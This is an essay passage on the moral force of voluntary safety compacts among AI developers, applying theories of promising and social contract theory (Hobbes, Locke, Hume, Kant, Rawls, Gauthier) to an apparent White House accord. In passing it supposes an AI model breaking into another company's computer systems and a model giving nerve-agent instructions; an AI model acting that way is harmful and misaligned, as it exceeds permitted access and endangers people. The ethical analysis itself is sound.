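Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, objects that predictions can raise expectations just as well as promises. For example, a woman will enjoy a party only if a man she knows of stays away. He tells her not to worry, because his doctor says a vaccine will keep him in bed for two days. This might reassure her more than his word would. Yet if the doctor is wrong, the man is free to go to the party, though perhaps he should warn her first. If he had promised to stay away, a warning would not have been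 enough.

### Promising as a power to bind oneself

Owens thinks that a promise gives the promisee authority over what the promiser does. If Ann promises Ben a lift home, Ben now decides whether she has to drive him. He can insist on the lift even if the walk would do him good, or he can release her from the promise. Owens argues that people often want this authority for its own sake, not only because it helps them predict what others will do.

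Other philosophers agree that people have a power to bind themselves but give different reasons for its value. Joseph Raz says it gives people more control over their lives and helps them cooperate. A promise rules out some options but makes others possible, much as deciding to write a symphony does. Seana Shiffrin says people need this power to have close relationships on equal terms.

Owens argues that a person takes on a promissory obligation only by communicating that she intends to take one on. This explains why someone can say, "I've decided to come and you can plan on it, but I'm not promising." Owens discusses a case from the legal scholar Charles Fried, in which a man sells a house and tells the buyer he intends to build his own home on the empty plot next door. Years later he sells the plot to someone who builds a petrol station. The homebuyer may be disappointed, but the seller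 need not have wronged him if he was sincere and promised nothing. Similarly, a company that announces a plan to delay a model has not necessarily promised to delay it.

A promise can create duties only for those who make it. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, contrasts a promise with a command, by which one person places an obligation on someone else. The six companies had no authority to command Amazon, so their accord could not bind it.

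Critics can reply that wanting a power does not show that anybody has it. Many people would like to cancel their debts by declaring them cancelled, but they cannot. Defenders can answer that cancelling a debt takes something from the lender, whereas a promise restricts only the person who makes it, and only if the promisee accepts. This makes the power easier to justify, but someone who shares Hume's doubts will still ask how words could create an obligation. Owens admits that he describes the interest behind promising in terms of rights and obligations, so his theory will not satisfy anyone who wants to explain obligation without relying on those concepts.

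I think the power account fits agreements between companies best, because it explains why the wording matters and why a party can't escape its duty just by giving notice. The practice account is a useful supplement, since people need a shared understanding of which words and signatures count as a promise.

### Why an agreement to keep agreements is no help

If someone doubts that compacts bind, having the companies first sign a general agreement to keep all their other agreements would not resolve the doubt. If signing an agreement creates an obligation, the companies don't need the general agreement. If it doesn't, they have no obligation to keep the general agreement either, and a further agreement to keep the general one would have the same defect.

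This regress affects any theory on which agreement is the source of all duties. Hume made a related point about motives. He argued that people have no natural inclination to keep promises, unlike the inclination parents have to care for their children, so the motive for keeping them must be a sense of duty. But a sense of duty presupposes an existing duty, so the duty needs some other source.

In *The Obligation to Keep a Promise*, Prichard (2002) thought that a person can create an obligation only by creating something else. For example, someone who has a child acquires a duty to look after it, and someone who hurts a friend's feelings acquires a duty to make amends. It is less obvious what a promise creates besides the obligation. Prichard rejected the promisee's expectation and the promiser's resolve as answers. He suggested instead that each of us has made something like an earlier, general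 promise not to say "I promise" and then fail to act.

If this were an ordinary promise, it would need yet another promise to make it binding. Prichard acknowledged that it might not really be a promise, and he offered the idea as a starting point for further work.

The regress shows that the duty to keep promises exists before any promise and does not rest on one. It is general and conditional, in that anyone who makes a valid promise must keep it. Google and Amazon both had this duty before the White House accord, just as everyone has a duty to return what they borrow. A man who has borrowed nothing has nothing to return, but if he borrows a ladder, he acquires a new duty to return that ladder, even though the general duty already applied to him.

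Signing a compact can give a developer a specific duty it did not have before, even though the general duty to keep one's word already existed. People who say that compacts only enforce existing duties could cite that general duty, but by the same reasoning nobody would ever acquire a new debt, since the general duty to repay debts exists before any loan.

### Creating a duty or triggering one

The philosopher David Enoch distinguishes between giving people a reason in the full sense and triggering a reason that they already had in conditional form. A grocer who raises the price of milk gives her customers a reason to buy less of it, but only by triggering the reason they already had not to spend too much. Requests and commands seem different, because the speaker means to give the listener a reason simply by speaking. Enoch argues that even these are a special kind of triggering.

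If the regress objection is right, promises trigger reasons too, because making a promise meets the condition of a standing duty to keep promises. A compact can still create obligations. If triggering a standing duty didn't count as creating an obligation, having a child would not create any obligations either, and the word "create" would have no use in ethics. The more useful test is still whether the developer would owe the same thing without having signed. By that test, Google's duty to have an independent board committee is new, provided that its signature was a valid promise.

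A promissory duty differs from other duties that an action can trigger, because the promiser takes it on on purpose and the promisee can cancel it. A developer that trains a more dangerous model triggers a duty to test it more thoroughly, whether it wants that duty or not. No one can release the developer from taking care over that model as Ben can release Ann from driving him home.

Riedener and Schwind, in *The Point of Promises*, come closer to denying that promises create anything. In their view, a promise "can't conjure forth obligations ex nihilo". The promiser already has a reason, which they call the point of the promise, to do something for the promisee's sake. The promise turns this reason into a duty by making it weightier and ruling out some of the considerations against it. In one of their examples, Alice promises Brandon that she will be at the pub at eight because it would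 be pleasant to have a drink together. Before she promised, she had some reason to go, but she could have stayed at home without wronging him.

Even on this view, a promise can create a new duty, though not a new reason. This seems to describe many clauses in AI compacts well. Developers already had a reason to let outsiders check their controls, because outsiders may notice dangers that employees miss or prefer to ignore. Promising to allow these checks makes that reason harder to set aside.

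Riedener and Schwind also use the purpose of a promise to decide what counts as keeping it. Alice breaks her promise if she arrives at eight and leaves a minute later. But a woman who promises to wear a red jacket so that a friend can spot her at a rally may wear an equally bright yellow coat if she tells him in time. By the same reasoning, a developer that hires auditors but gives them nothing to examine has not kept a promise to have audits. A developer that openly replaces its auditors with something clearly at least as good for the people the auditors were protecting may have kept it.

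Owens would disagree with Riedener and Schwind about what happens when the reason for a promise disappears. Suppose a man promises a collector his model of a famous ship, and she then gives up collecting but still wants it as firewood. Riedener and Schwind say he need not hand it over. On Owens's account, she may demand what he promised for any reason, good or bad. So if outside audits turned out to be useless, Riedener and Schwind would expect the duty to lapse, whereas Owens would expect the companies to ask for release first. Asking is probably the better rule for AI developers, because they have a financial interest in finding audits useless.

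### Promising what one already owes

Developers already owed much of what they promise in voluntary agreements. But a promise can add to an existing duty even when it requires no new action.

A young man promises a woman that he will stay sober to drive her daughter home. He already had a duty to the daughter and everyone else on the road to drive sober, but his promise gives the mother a claim of her own. If he drinks and drives, he has been reckless and has also broken his word to her, so he owes her a separate apology even if everyone gets home safely. If she released him from his promise, it would still be wrong for him to drive drunk.

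The promise can also take away some of his discretion. Raz calls the reasons that promises provide "exclusionary" because, besides favouring the promised action, they rule out acting on many of the ordinary reasons against it. Before he promised, the young man might have asked himself whether one small beer would matter. If he promised the mother not to drink at all, that question is settled unless something much more serious comes up.

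Loss of discretion could matter a lot for AI testing. Duball, citing a New York Times report based on company emails, writes that OpenAI executives called for faster testing of models and that the testing lacked adequate security checks. A company that owes only reasonable care may weigh the drawbacks of delay against the danger, and its executives can easily persuade themselves that the danger is small. If the company has promised the government to complete certain checks before going ahead, a competitor's launch date is no longer a good reason to skip them, though a medical emergency that the model could help solve might be.

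How much a promise adds depends on the duty that already existed. If a man kills someone he had promised not to kill, the broken promise hardly makes the killing worse. Likewise, if another of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face would complain mainly about the break-in, not the White House accord. A promise adds more when the existing duty is vague, because a vague duty leaves the developer more choices to give up.

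### What experiments show about keeping promises

People might keep their promises because they dislike disappointing others or because they care about keeping their word. These motives are hard to tell apart because a promise usually raises the other person's expectations. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated them by giving some people a new partner after they had made a promise.

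Vanberg recruited 192 students in Jena, Germany. In each of eight rounds, two students exchanged short messages, and a computer then picked one of them to choose between two payouts. The decider could keep 14 euros and leave the other student with nothing, or take 10 euros and let the other student roll a die for a five-in-six chance of 12 euros. The generous choice cost the decider 4 euros and was worth 10 euros on average to the other student. In 79 percent of cases, a student's messages included a promise, or at least a statement of intent, to be generous.

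The computer then switched half of the deciders to a new partner. The switched deciders knew about the change and could read the new partner's earlier messages, but the partners did not know who had been switched. A partner who had received a promise from someone else therefore expected about as much as one who was still paired with the person who made the promise. If deciders cared only about their partners' expectations, they should have treated both kinds of partner alike.

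| Situation of a decider who had promised | Chose the generous option | Average estimate of what the partner expected (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Faced the person who received the promise | 73% | 0.80 |
| Faced someone with a promise from another student | 54% | 0.76 |
| Faced someone with no promise | 52% | 0.62 |

The small difference in expectations between the first two rows was not statistically significant, but the difference in behaviour was. Deciders thought that partners who had received a promise from someone else expected more than partners who had received none, yet treated them no better. Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep their own word. This preference has limits, since more than a quarter of deciders broke a promise to their current partner to gain 4 euros.

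Later experiments suggest expectations matter as well. Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation*, asked nearly 800 people online to imagine that they had told a seller they would buy something for $100, and had then found it elsewhere for $85. In some scenarios they had promised to buy it, while in others they had said that they planned to but could not promise. The scenarios also varied in how sure the seller was that the buyer would come back.

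When the seller was certain that the buyer would not return, a promise raised the average stated chance of buying from that seller from 10 to 37 percent. When the seller was certain that the buyer would return, a promise raised it from 30 to 67 percent. Participants therefore gave weight to both the promise and the seller's expectations, and expectations mattered somewhat more after a promise. But the shop was imaginary, so participants gave up nothing by saying they would keep a promise.

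Vanberg's result may also depend on both students being able to make promises. In a version where messages went only one way, promisers treated people who had received a similar promise from someone else about as well as those they had promised themselves. Perhaps exchanging promises creates a stronger commitment than making one alone. If so, a joint accord might influence its signers more than a unilateral pledge would. Still, experiments with students and small sums are weak evidence about company boards, and they measure behavior rather than obligations.

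### Whether a company can promise

Companies make promises every day when they borrow money or guarantee a washing machine, although some accounts of promising don't easily apply to them. Hume traced moral duties to human feelings, which companies don't have, and Shiffrin's argument about close relationships is a poor fit for a firm with thousands of employees. Raz says institutions can hold the power to change duties, but that its value to them needs a somewhat different explanation. A likely explanation is that lenders, customers and governments could not safely deal with a company that couldn't commit itself.

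The objection that only human beings can have moral duties does not support the view that compacts merely enforce duties AI companies already have. If a company cannot take on a duty by making a promise, it is hard to see how it could owe the public reasonable care.

When an executive signs for a company, the duty normally belongs to the company. A new chief executive can't refuse to repay a company loan just because her predecessor signed for it. If Sundar Pichai retired, Google would still have to keep whatever it promised through him in September 2026. His successor's job would include keeping that promise, even if she thought the accord was a mistake. She could ask the promisee to release Google, or argue that circumstances had changed, but the change of chief executive would not by itself end the duty.

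The comparison with a loan is imperfect, because a borrower receives money and must give it back. But the signers of the accord may also have received something, in the form of lighter regulation. Duball describes the pact as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. A successor who wanted to keep that benefit but drop the commitments would be in a weak position.

It is less clear how far an executive's authority extends. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI although Sam Altman is its chief executive, and the accord's fourth layer concerns boards of directors, who supervise executives. Still, the other parties could reasonably assume that a senior executive who signs at the White House speaks for the company. A board that disagreed should have said so promptly. If it kept quiet while the company took credit for the accord, it could hardly claim later that nobody had consulted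 it.

### Who can hold the companies to their word

The other companies are the easiest promisees to identify, because their executives signed the same page and could accept one another's promises immediately. Jensen Huang said afterwards that developers were "moving together as one", according to Duball. If Meta stopped attending the agreed meetings on standards, the other five would have grounds to complain.

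Meta's competitors might have reason to feel cheated if they had paid for audits and Meta had not. But it would be odd if only rivals could complain about missing safety controls, since the people in danger from a badly controlled model are mostly outsiders.

The president also signed, so perhaps the companies promised the government. A future president could then release them, for example by telling them that audits were a waste of money. Whether that release would be valid depends on the capacity in which Trump accepted the promise. A man who lends out his own lawnmower can let the borrower keep it, but a guardian who accepts a promise on behalf of a child should release the promiser only if that is good for the child. If Trump accepted the companies' promise on behalf of the public, his successors should release the companies only if that is good for the public.

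A promise made directly to the public raises a problem about acceptance. According to the philosopher Stephen Darwall, a promise exists only if the promisee accepts it, or at least does not reject it. Most people have probably never read the accord. But Hallie Liberto argues that promisees can be absent, or not yet identified, when the obligation begins, and can accept afterwards. For example, an owner who offers a reward for a lost cat makes a promise to the finder before anybody knows who that will be.

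Theories of promising differ on when a company's public promise creates a duty. Under Scanlon's Principle F, the company would owe performance only to people who knew about its assurance, wanted it and believed it, which excludes anyone who doubted it or never heard about it. On Owens's account, the public must be able to insist on performance or waive it, which it can probably do only through elected representatives. On the practice account, publicly making a recognised form of promise may be enough.

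Alternatively, the accord may resemble an oath more than a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kyle Fruh's view that oaths are voluntary obligations without a promisee. Doctors who swear to follow a professional code, for instance, need not be promising anyone in particular. If developers had sworn something similar, they could not release one another from it. But nobody would have special standing to demand that they keep it, and that standing is one of the main advantages of a promise.

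On the most plausible reading of the White House accord, the companies owe the regular meetings to one another but owe the controls and audits to the public, with the government accepting that promise on the public's behalf. They therefore could not cancel the controls and audits by a vote among themselves. Mark Zuckerberg's remarks to reporters support this reading, because he presented the accord as a start and said the companies would do more.

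Anthropic pledged unilaterally to admit outside evaluators, so there are no other signatories to whom it could have made the promise. The evaluators might have a claim once they begin work, and the public might have one if Anthropic meant to commit itself rather than only announce a policy. If nobody outside the company has a claim, the pledge is more like the house seller's plan for the empty plot, which he was free to change.

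## What social contract theory says about agreements without a common authority

The agreements considered here lack a common authority, meaning a body over all the parties that can judge breaches and compel performance. Ann and Ben live in a country with courts and police, but neither would think of using them over a lift home. The companies that signed the White House accord also operate in such a country, but no court or regulator there has the job of deciding whether they have kept it. A pacing agreement between American and Chinese developers would be even further from having a common authority, since no government rules both.

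Philosophers have long argued about what agreements without a common authority are worth, because many of them traced government itself to an agreement made before any government existed. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), thought this agreement was the only way out of a war of everyone against everyone. John Locke, in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), believed that people already had rights and duties in the "state of nature", meaning life without a government. David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), denied that the duty to obey a government came from a promise. Immanuel Kant argued in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797) that people have a duty to live under common laws whether or not they have agreed to. John Rawls in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and David Gauthier in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) used imaginary agreements to work out what is fair.

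| Author | What people owe before any agreement | Do agreements bind without a common authority? | What the authority adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | To want peace, and to act peacefully once it is safe | Yes, once one side has performed; before that, only until a reasonable new suspicion arises | Security, without which mutual promises are unreliable |
| Locke | Not to harm others, and to help preserve them | Yes | Known laws, impartial judges and the power to back them |
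| Hume | What instinct and the needs of society require | Yes | Order, and protection of the weak from the strong |
| Kant | To respect others' rights and to join them under common laws | Provisionally | A public decision about what each person's rights are |
| Rawls | Natural duties, such as not injuring others | Yes, if the arrangement is fair | Confidence that others are doing their share |
| Gauthier | Not to gain by making others worse off | Yes, if the bargaining started from a fair position and enough others comply | Less need to rely on trust |

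### What people owe before they agree

In Hobbes's state of nature, everyone is in danger from everyone else, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. People may do whatever they judge necessary to survive, so each has a right to everything, including other people's bodies, and nobody acts unjustly. Reason supplies rules, which Hobbes calls laws of nature, and the main one is to seek peace. These rules oblige people to want peace, but not to act peacefully until others will too, because someone who kept every promise while nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others".

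AI developers are not in this condition, because they live under governments whose laws already require reasonable care, and Hobbes thought that subjects had to obey such laws. If developers were in this condition, a compact would create nearly all their duties, and a company that released a dangerous model before signing would have wronged nobody. Hobbes's permission also depends on mortal danger. A company that tests its models while its rivals do not may lose customers, but that loss does not put anyone's life in danger.

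Hobbes's argument is stronger when applied to states, which he compared to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other. A government that expects an enemy to use AI to conquer it is in something close to his state of nature.

Locke thought that people without a government are free but may not do whatever they like. Since none of them is naturally another's superior, "no one ought to harm another in his life, health, liberty, or possessions". He also gave a religious reason, that people belong to the God who made them, but the argument from equality does not depend on it. If people do not exist for one another's use, then no one may risk another person's life for profit.

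Locke adds that people should do what they can to preserve the rest of mankind when their own survival isn't at stake. This duty goes further than the law on rescue. On Locke's view, a developer would have to warn a rival about a dangerous training method. He doesn't say how much a person must give up short of survival, so it is less clear whether the developer would also have to share its research.

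Rawls's distinction between natural duties and obligations fits AI compacts closely. Everyone has natural duties, such as not injuring people, whatever they have agreed to, and owes them to people in general. A cruel man can't excuse himself by pointing out that he never promised not to be cruel. Obligations come from something a person has chosen to do, such as making a promise or taking office, and she normally owes them to particular people. By this test, the accord's clause against models that break into computer systems mostly repeats a natural duty, while attending the regular meetings on standards is an obligation.

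Rawls thought that a promise not to kill someone would normally be ridiculous, because it would suggest that killing them was permissible before. He allowed an exception where the promiser would otherwise have a right to kill, as a soldier in a just war might. A pledge to stop AI development is like the soldier's promise if developers currently have a right to continue, and like the ridiculous promise if they don't. Hobbes similarly wrote that when someone vows to God to do what the law of nature already commands, only the law binds him. This is too strong, since promising a parent to drive their daughter home sober gives the parent a separate claim, even though the driver already had a duty to stay sober.

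Someone who believes that all duties come from agreement could answer that companies that do business in a society tacitly agree to keep its members safe. Hume attacked the political version of this idea, held by one party in his day, that subjects must obey their government because they had tacitly promised to. He argued that people must keep their promises because society could not function if they didn't. But society could not function without government either, so that need directly supports the duty to obey. Hume concluded of the two duties that "we gain nothing by resolving the one into the other".

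Hume's reasoning also applies to endangering people. Nobody would be safe in a society whose members could take any risk they liked with each other's lives, so developers must take care whether or not their business licences imply a promise to do so. Hume's argument still allows compacts to add duties. For example, society can manage without regular meetings between Google and Meta, so only a promise or a law could oblige the companies to hold them.

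### Whether an agreement binds if nobody can enforce it

Hobbes calls an agreement a covenant when at least one party is to perform later and the other trusts it to do so. Suppose two developers, Alpha and Beta, agree that Alpha will delay its next model until summer and Beta will then delay its own until winter. With no authority over them, Alpha has no assurance that Beta will do its part once Alpha has given up its lead. Hobbes thinks words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed, so whoever performs first hands himself over to his enemy. He concludes that in the state of nature such a covenant is void "upon any reasonable suspicion".

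Hobbes restricts when Alpha can use this excuse. The suspicion must come from something that arises after the agreement, such as a sign that Beta does not intend to perform. News that Beta had secretly started training a larger model would qualify. But if Alpha knew when it signed that Beta was ruthless and that nobody could punish Beta, it can't use either fact as an excuse later, since it promised despite knowing both.

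Hobbes uses the same reasoning against people who refused to keep faith with heretics. He argues that if a man's faults are bad enough to cancel an agreement with him, they should have prevented the agreement in the first place. On this view, the companies that signed the White House accord cannot use each other's competitiveness as a reason to leave it, because they had already competed for years when they signed.

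In his next chapter Hobbes seems to take a harder line, writing that mutual promises without security on either side "are no covenants". The more natural reading is still that an agreement stands until something new makes distrust reasonable. If Alpha and Beta never had an agreement, as the literal reading implies, his rule about new suspicions would have no use, since it concerns valid agreements that later become invalid. But people in the state of nature judge for themselves whether their fears are reasonable, so a developer that wants to leave will probably find a reason for distrust.

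Hobbes is much stricter once one party has performed. If Alpha has waited until summer, Beta must wait until winter, even if nobody can force it to. Beta has received what it bargained for and no longer runs the risk of going first. Hobbes's example is a prisoner of war whose captor releases him in return for a promise of ransom. The prisoner must pay, although he promised out of fear and no court has authority over them both. Hobbes thinks that even a promise to a thief binds until the civil law cancels it, whereas Hume thought that a promise to a robber did not bind. An exchange of research works like the ransom. If Google hands over its safety findings first, Anthropic can't justify withholding its own by saying that Google has no way to force it to share them.

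A character Hobbes calls the fool asks why anyone should keep their side of an agreement after the other party has kept theirs, if doing so doesn't benefit them. The fool accepts that people call breaking the agreement unjust, but he thinks it may still be reasonable, particularly when the gain is so large that whoever breaks it no longer needs to fear anyone's anger or power. A company that expected to gain an unbeatable lead in AI by breaking a promise would be reasoning the same way.

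Hobbes replies that a gamble that will probably ruin someone is foolish even if luck makes it succeed, so the fool can't defend himself by pointing to people who got away with it. He also argues that nobody can survive alone in a dangerous world. If a man says openly that it is reasonable to cheat his allies, others will admit him to an alliance only by mistake, and he would be unwise to stake his life on their staying mistaken. Hobbes adds that someone who tries to seize a kingdom by treachery can't reasonably expect to succeed, and that if he does, he teaches others to do the same to him.

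These replies work well against a company that will need partners, investors or a friendly government next year. Like Hume's appeal to self-interest, they are weaker against a company that cheats in secret or would not need partners once it had won. Hobbes mostly denies that anyone can count on such a victory. He was probably right about kingdoms, but nobody knows whether a lead in AI could become large enough to make the winner independent of everyone else.

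Even if the replies succeed, they show only that keeping one's word is prudent. Locke thought it was also a duty. He wrote that a Swiss and an Indian who strike a bargain in the woods of America must keep it, because keeping faith "belongs to men, as men, and not as members of society". Locke asserts this more than he argues for it, but Hume reached the same conclusion in the *Treatise* on different grounds. Hume held that promises bound people before governments existed, and that the first governments got their authority from the promises of those who set them up.

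Locke held that only an agreement to form a single political community takes the parties out of the state of nature. He counted the rulers of independent states as living in the state of nature, whether or not they had formed leagues with each other. On this view, a treaty on AI between the United States and China would bind both governments but still leave them without a common judge.

Gauthier adopts much of Hobbes's approach, but he thinks that a rational person keeps a fair agreement even when cheating would pay, roughly because trustworthy people get more chances to cooperate. He asks readers to imagine masters who hold slaves by force. The masters offer to put away their whips if the slaves keep serving them, and the slaves accept. Both sides are better off than before, but the former slaves have no reason to keep the bargain once the whips are gone, since they accepted it only to escape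 the masters' violence.

Gauthier therefore wants bargaining to start from a position in which nobody keeps what they gained by making others worse off. He adapts this condition from Locke's theory of property and calls it the Lockean proviso. It implies that Hobbes's prisoner would owe no ransom to a captor who had no right to seize him.

The proviso matters for bargains between developers and governments. Suppose a company offers to test its models for serious dangers if the government promises not to regulate it. If the company already owed the public those tests, it is asking for a concession in return for no longer doing something wrong. It could more fairly ask for something in return for its trade secrets, which it had no duty to share. If the signers of the White House accord received lighter regulation in exchange for their audits and controls, then they already owed the public part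 of what they gave.

### What a common authority adds

According to Locke, people in the state of nature lack a settled law accepted by everyone as the standard, an impartial judge, and the power to carry out the judge's decisions. The White House accord lacks them too. It does not define "alignment", each company decides for itself whether its controls are robust, and nobody has the power to enforce a judgment. Locke expected people in this position to judge badly even if they understood their duties, because self-interest makes them slow to see that a rule applies to them.

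Hobbes thought that people who disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement should submit to an arbitrator. He ruled out anyone who would profit from one side's victory, because that interest is in effect a bribe, even if the person could not avoid it. An outside auditor has this problem if the developer chooses it, pays it and can replace it after an unfavorable report.

In Locke's view, people keep the duties they had before government, and government often defines those duties more closely and adds known penalties. He would presumably expect an authority over AI developers to do the same. A company that had always owed the public reasonable care would then learn what counted as reasonable and what the penalty was for falling short.

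Kant thought that even unbiased, well-disposed people need a common authority, because each does what seems right to him and nobody has the standing to impose his opinion on the rest. Two careful developers might honestly disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster is acceptable. Ripstein (2009), in *Force and Freedom*, explains that Kant's argument gives a separate reason for each branch of government, because people need someone to make the law, someone to apply it to particular disputes and someone to enforce it.

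Kant holds that until people have a common authority, they own what they acquire by contract only provisionally. Someone who buys a field in the state of nature has a real claim to it, but no public decision has settled where the field ends, and no public power protects the claim. Similarly, a company that promises to have "robust" controls has a duty to do something, but nobody has the authority to decide whether it has done enough.

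Kant concludes that people who can't avoid affecting one another have a duty to leave the state of nature and live under common laws. They have this duty before they agree to anything, and he thinks they may force one another to live under such laws. *The Postulate of Public Right* (Capps and Rivers, 2024) emphasises that Kant treated this claim as a postulate of practical reason, which makes the idea of the state the culmination of his practical philosophy. He did not derive the claim from experience of how violent people are.

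AI developers already live under national laws, so Kant's duty literally applies to them only where no shared law does, chiefly between countries. But his reasoning also bears on questions that national law has left open, and it suggests that a developer should help bring about a law on frontier AI whether or not it has signed a compact. The accord's signers wrote that it may make sense to turn their four layers into law over time. Kant would think this less optional, and on his reasoning a company would be wrong to cite its voluntary pledges as a reason to have no law.

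Rawls's natural duty of justice supports a similar conclusion but requires less. People must comply with just institutions that apply to them and help to establish just ones where none exist, at least if the burden on them is small. Answering a legislature's questions honestly would be a small burden for a developer. Supporting a regulator with the power to halt its main product could be a large one, and Rawls's duty might not require this. Rawls also thought that even fair-minded people need some penalties in place, because penalties give each person reason to trust that the others are complying.

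### Whether an industry can make binding norms for itself

Legislatures are slow, and none covers the whole world. The business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee argued in *Ties That Bind* (1999) that industries can create some binding norms without a legislature. They called their view integrative social contracts theory because it combines a hypothetical agreement with real ones.

The hypothetical agreement is among everyone who takes part in economic life. Donaldson and Dunfee think that these people would see that no single code could suit every trade and culture, and would therefore leave each community some "moral free space" in which to set its own norms. The real agreements are the understandings, often unwritten, that exist within industries, firms and professions. A norm of this kind binds the members of a community when it meets these conditions:

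- The members consent to it, and they are free to argue against it or leave.
- Most members approve of following it and disapprove of breaking it, and well over half of them do follow it.
- It is compatible with "hypernorms", principles so basic that people can use them to judge all other norms. Donaldson and Dunfee look for these where religions, philosophies and cultures converge.

Further rules deal with conflicts between communities. One lets a community apply its own norms to its internal dealings as long as those dealings do not seriously harm anyone else.

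Under this theory, conduct matters more than signatures. If frontier developers regularly told one another about dangerous incidents, and engineers throughout the industry would be ashamed to hide one, this norm could bind a developer that had never signed anything. There would be no norm on audits if companies signed an agreement about them and then all ignored it, though their promise might still bind them.

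A promise binds only those who make it, so Donaldson and Dunfee need another explanation of how a norm could bind a company that did not sign. They can say that a company consents to an industry's norms by staying in the industry. Hume doubted this kind of consent. He compared a poor man who stays in his native country to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and must accept the captain's rule or jump into the sea.

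Amazon had more choice than Hume's man who was carried onto a ship asleep, since it chose to enter AI and could leave, though at a loss. But Hume also thought that staying counts as consent only if a person believes he has a choice in the matter. A company that openly rejects a norm while remaining in the industry has hardly consented to it. If it hides a dangerous incident, the better complaint is that it endangered people, rather than that it broke an agreement.

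Some critics think that integrative social contracts theory gives too little guidance. A hypernorm such as respect for human life does not tell a developer how long to test a model. In *The internal morality of contracting*, Van Oosterhout, Heugens and Kaptein (2006) take this criticism seriously, although they call the theory arguably the most promising one in business ethics. They want to improve it with moral rules found in the practice of contracting itself, without bringing in others from elsewhere.

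Boatright objected that contract-based theories of business ethics contain too little moral substance. *Contractualism vindicated* (2007) replied that contracting was never morally neutral. People who make a contract expect it to benefit both sides and to be effective. Without these expectations, nobody would understand what they were doing as contracting.

This objection to treating contracts as morally neutral is useful against some of the accord's wording. A clause that no conduct could breach, such as one recording what the signers "believe" companies should do, can hardly be effective as an agreement. But the two expectations mainly protect the parties to the contract. A price cartel can benefit all its members and work perfectly while wronging its customers, who had no part in it.

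Van Oosterhout and Heugens (2009), in *Extant Social Contracts in Global Business Regulation*, think real agreements deserve more attention in their own right. They want to revive the idea of an "extant" social contract, one that people actually have with each other, and expect it to be most useful for the private regulation of international business. Compacts among AI developers are a good candidate for this approach because their terms are written down, so nobody has to infer what hypothetical parties would have accepted, and it is easy to see who did not take part.

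### People whom a compact leaves out

Social contract theorists mean their contract to include everyone it governs. In Hobbes's version, each person tells every other that he will give up his right to govern himself if the other does the same. Everyone who must obey has therefore agreed, and everyone gets protection in return. The parties to the White House accord are six companies and a president, but a badly controlled model could endanger people all over the world.

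A theory designed for whole societies may not suit business without changes. *A contractual perspective on organisational integrity* proposes that business ethicists modify Rawls's social contract before using it. Its example is the UN Global Compact, a set of principles that companies volunteer to follow, and it finds that most business ethicists seem largely unaware of how the two kinds of contract differ.

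In one respect the accord is a better contract than most governments have, because its parties actually signed it. Hume wrote that almost every government began in conquest or usurpation, and he called consent the best and most sacred foundation of government where it exists. However, the signatures on the accord are evidence only of what the signers accepted.

Nobody asked the public about the accord, but the public would probably have accepted it if the alternative was no accord, since weak audits are better than none. That doesn't mean the public would accept the audits as all that developers owe. Rawls asks what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Someone who might turn out to be either an AI executive or a nurse exposed to an engineered epidemic would want the audits, but would be unlikely to agree that completing them excused developers for whatever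 happened next.

The companies therefore can't reduce what they owe outsiders by agreeing among themselves. The argument has four steps:

1. Each developer owes outsiders reasonable care, whether or not it signs a compact.
2. Only the people to whom it owes this care, or someone entitled to act for them, can waive it.
3. The other developers are neither.
4. So an agreement among developers leaves the duty of care as it was.

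Hobbes and Locke both support the second step. Hobbes wrote that private people may forgive one another's debts but not robbery or violence, because these also wrong the commonwealth. Locke thought that a magistrate could sometimes waive a criminal's punishment for the public good, but that only the victim could waive the compensation he was owed. Locke also held that nobody can transfer to others more power than he has himself. No developer has a right to recklessly risk a stranger's life, so six developers cannot grant one another that right.

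Suppose the six companies agree that one week of testing is enough for any model. None of them can then complain that another tested for only a week. But if a week was plainly too short to find a serious danger, people injured by a model can still complain, and the companies cannot justify themselves by pointing to their agreement.

When an AI developer breaks an agreement with other developers, outsiders may have no complaint about the broken promise itself. Hobbes imagines a master who orders his servant to give money to a stranger. If the servant disobeys, the stranger loses the money, but the servant has wronged only the master, whom he had agreed to obey. Likewise, if developers promised audits only to one another, a member of the public harmed because an audit wasn't done has not been wronged by a broken promise to her. She can still object that the developer was careless with her life,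 which is usually the more serious charge.

Gauthier's theory offers outsiders less protection. He considers people who dump waste in a river and kill the fish of fishermen downstream. As long as the two groups have nothing to do with each other, the polluters do not violate his proviso against gaining by making others worse off, because they would be just as well off if nobody lived downstream. The proviso applies once the groups begin to trade or cooperate. Developers do trade with much of the public, but people who have nothing to offer them, including people not yet born, would be in the position of the fishermen before trade began. This is a better reason to doubt Gauthier's theory than to conclude that developers are permitted to endanger such people.

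Kant argues that only the united will of the people may make laws, because a person who decides for someone else may always wrong her, while people who decide together about their own affairs cannot wrong one another. Aidan Gomez's objection to letting a few "commercially aligned companies" write the rules for AI is similar. Even if the companies wrote good rules, the people who would bear the risks would have had no part in the decision.

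Governments can partly fill this gap by acting for the public. Legislatures often decide how much risk people must put up with, for example from car exhausts or chemical plants, and they could do the same for AI. A president's signature on a one-page accord is a weaker basis for such a decision. Locke thought even the highest power in a state must serve the public good and govern by settled, published laws rather than improvised decrees. A government also has authority to speak only for its own people. Neither India nor Brazil is on the Dutch list of states supporting the Paris Call, though an epidemic that began with a misused model could easily reach both.

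An agreement may require something its parties have no right to do. Suppose that several companies agree to release their new models on the same day, so that none gets ahead, and one of them discovers the night before that its model gives working instructions for making a nerve agent. Hobbes held that people who vow to do something against the law of nature vow in vain, and the same seems true of a promise to release this model. The company wrongs nobody by withholding it. But it should tell the others at once, and any company whose model has the same fault must withhold it too.

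## How an agreement can settle what a vague duty requires

A company must withhold a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, whatever it has agreed with its rivals. Few safety questions are that clear. Careful people could disagree about which tests to run, how much danger is too much, or how many days to wait before deploying a model. An agreement that picks one of the acceptable answers specifies what the duty not to endanger others requires.

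### Filling in what reason leaves open

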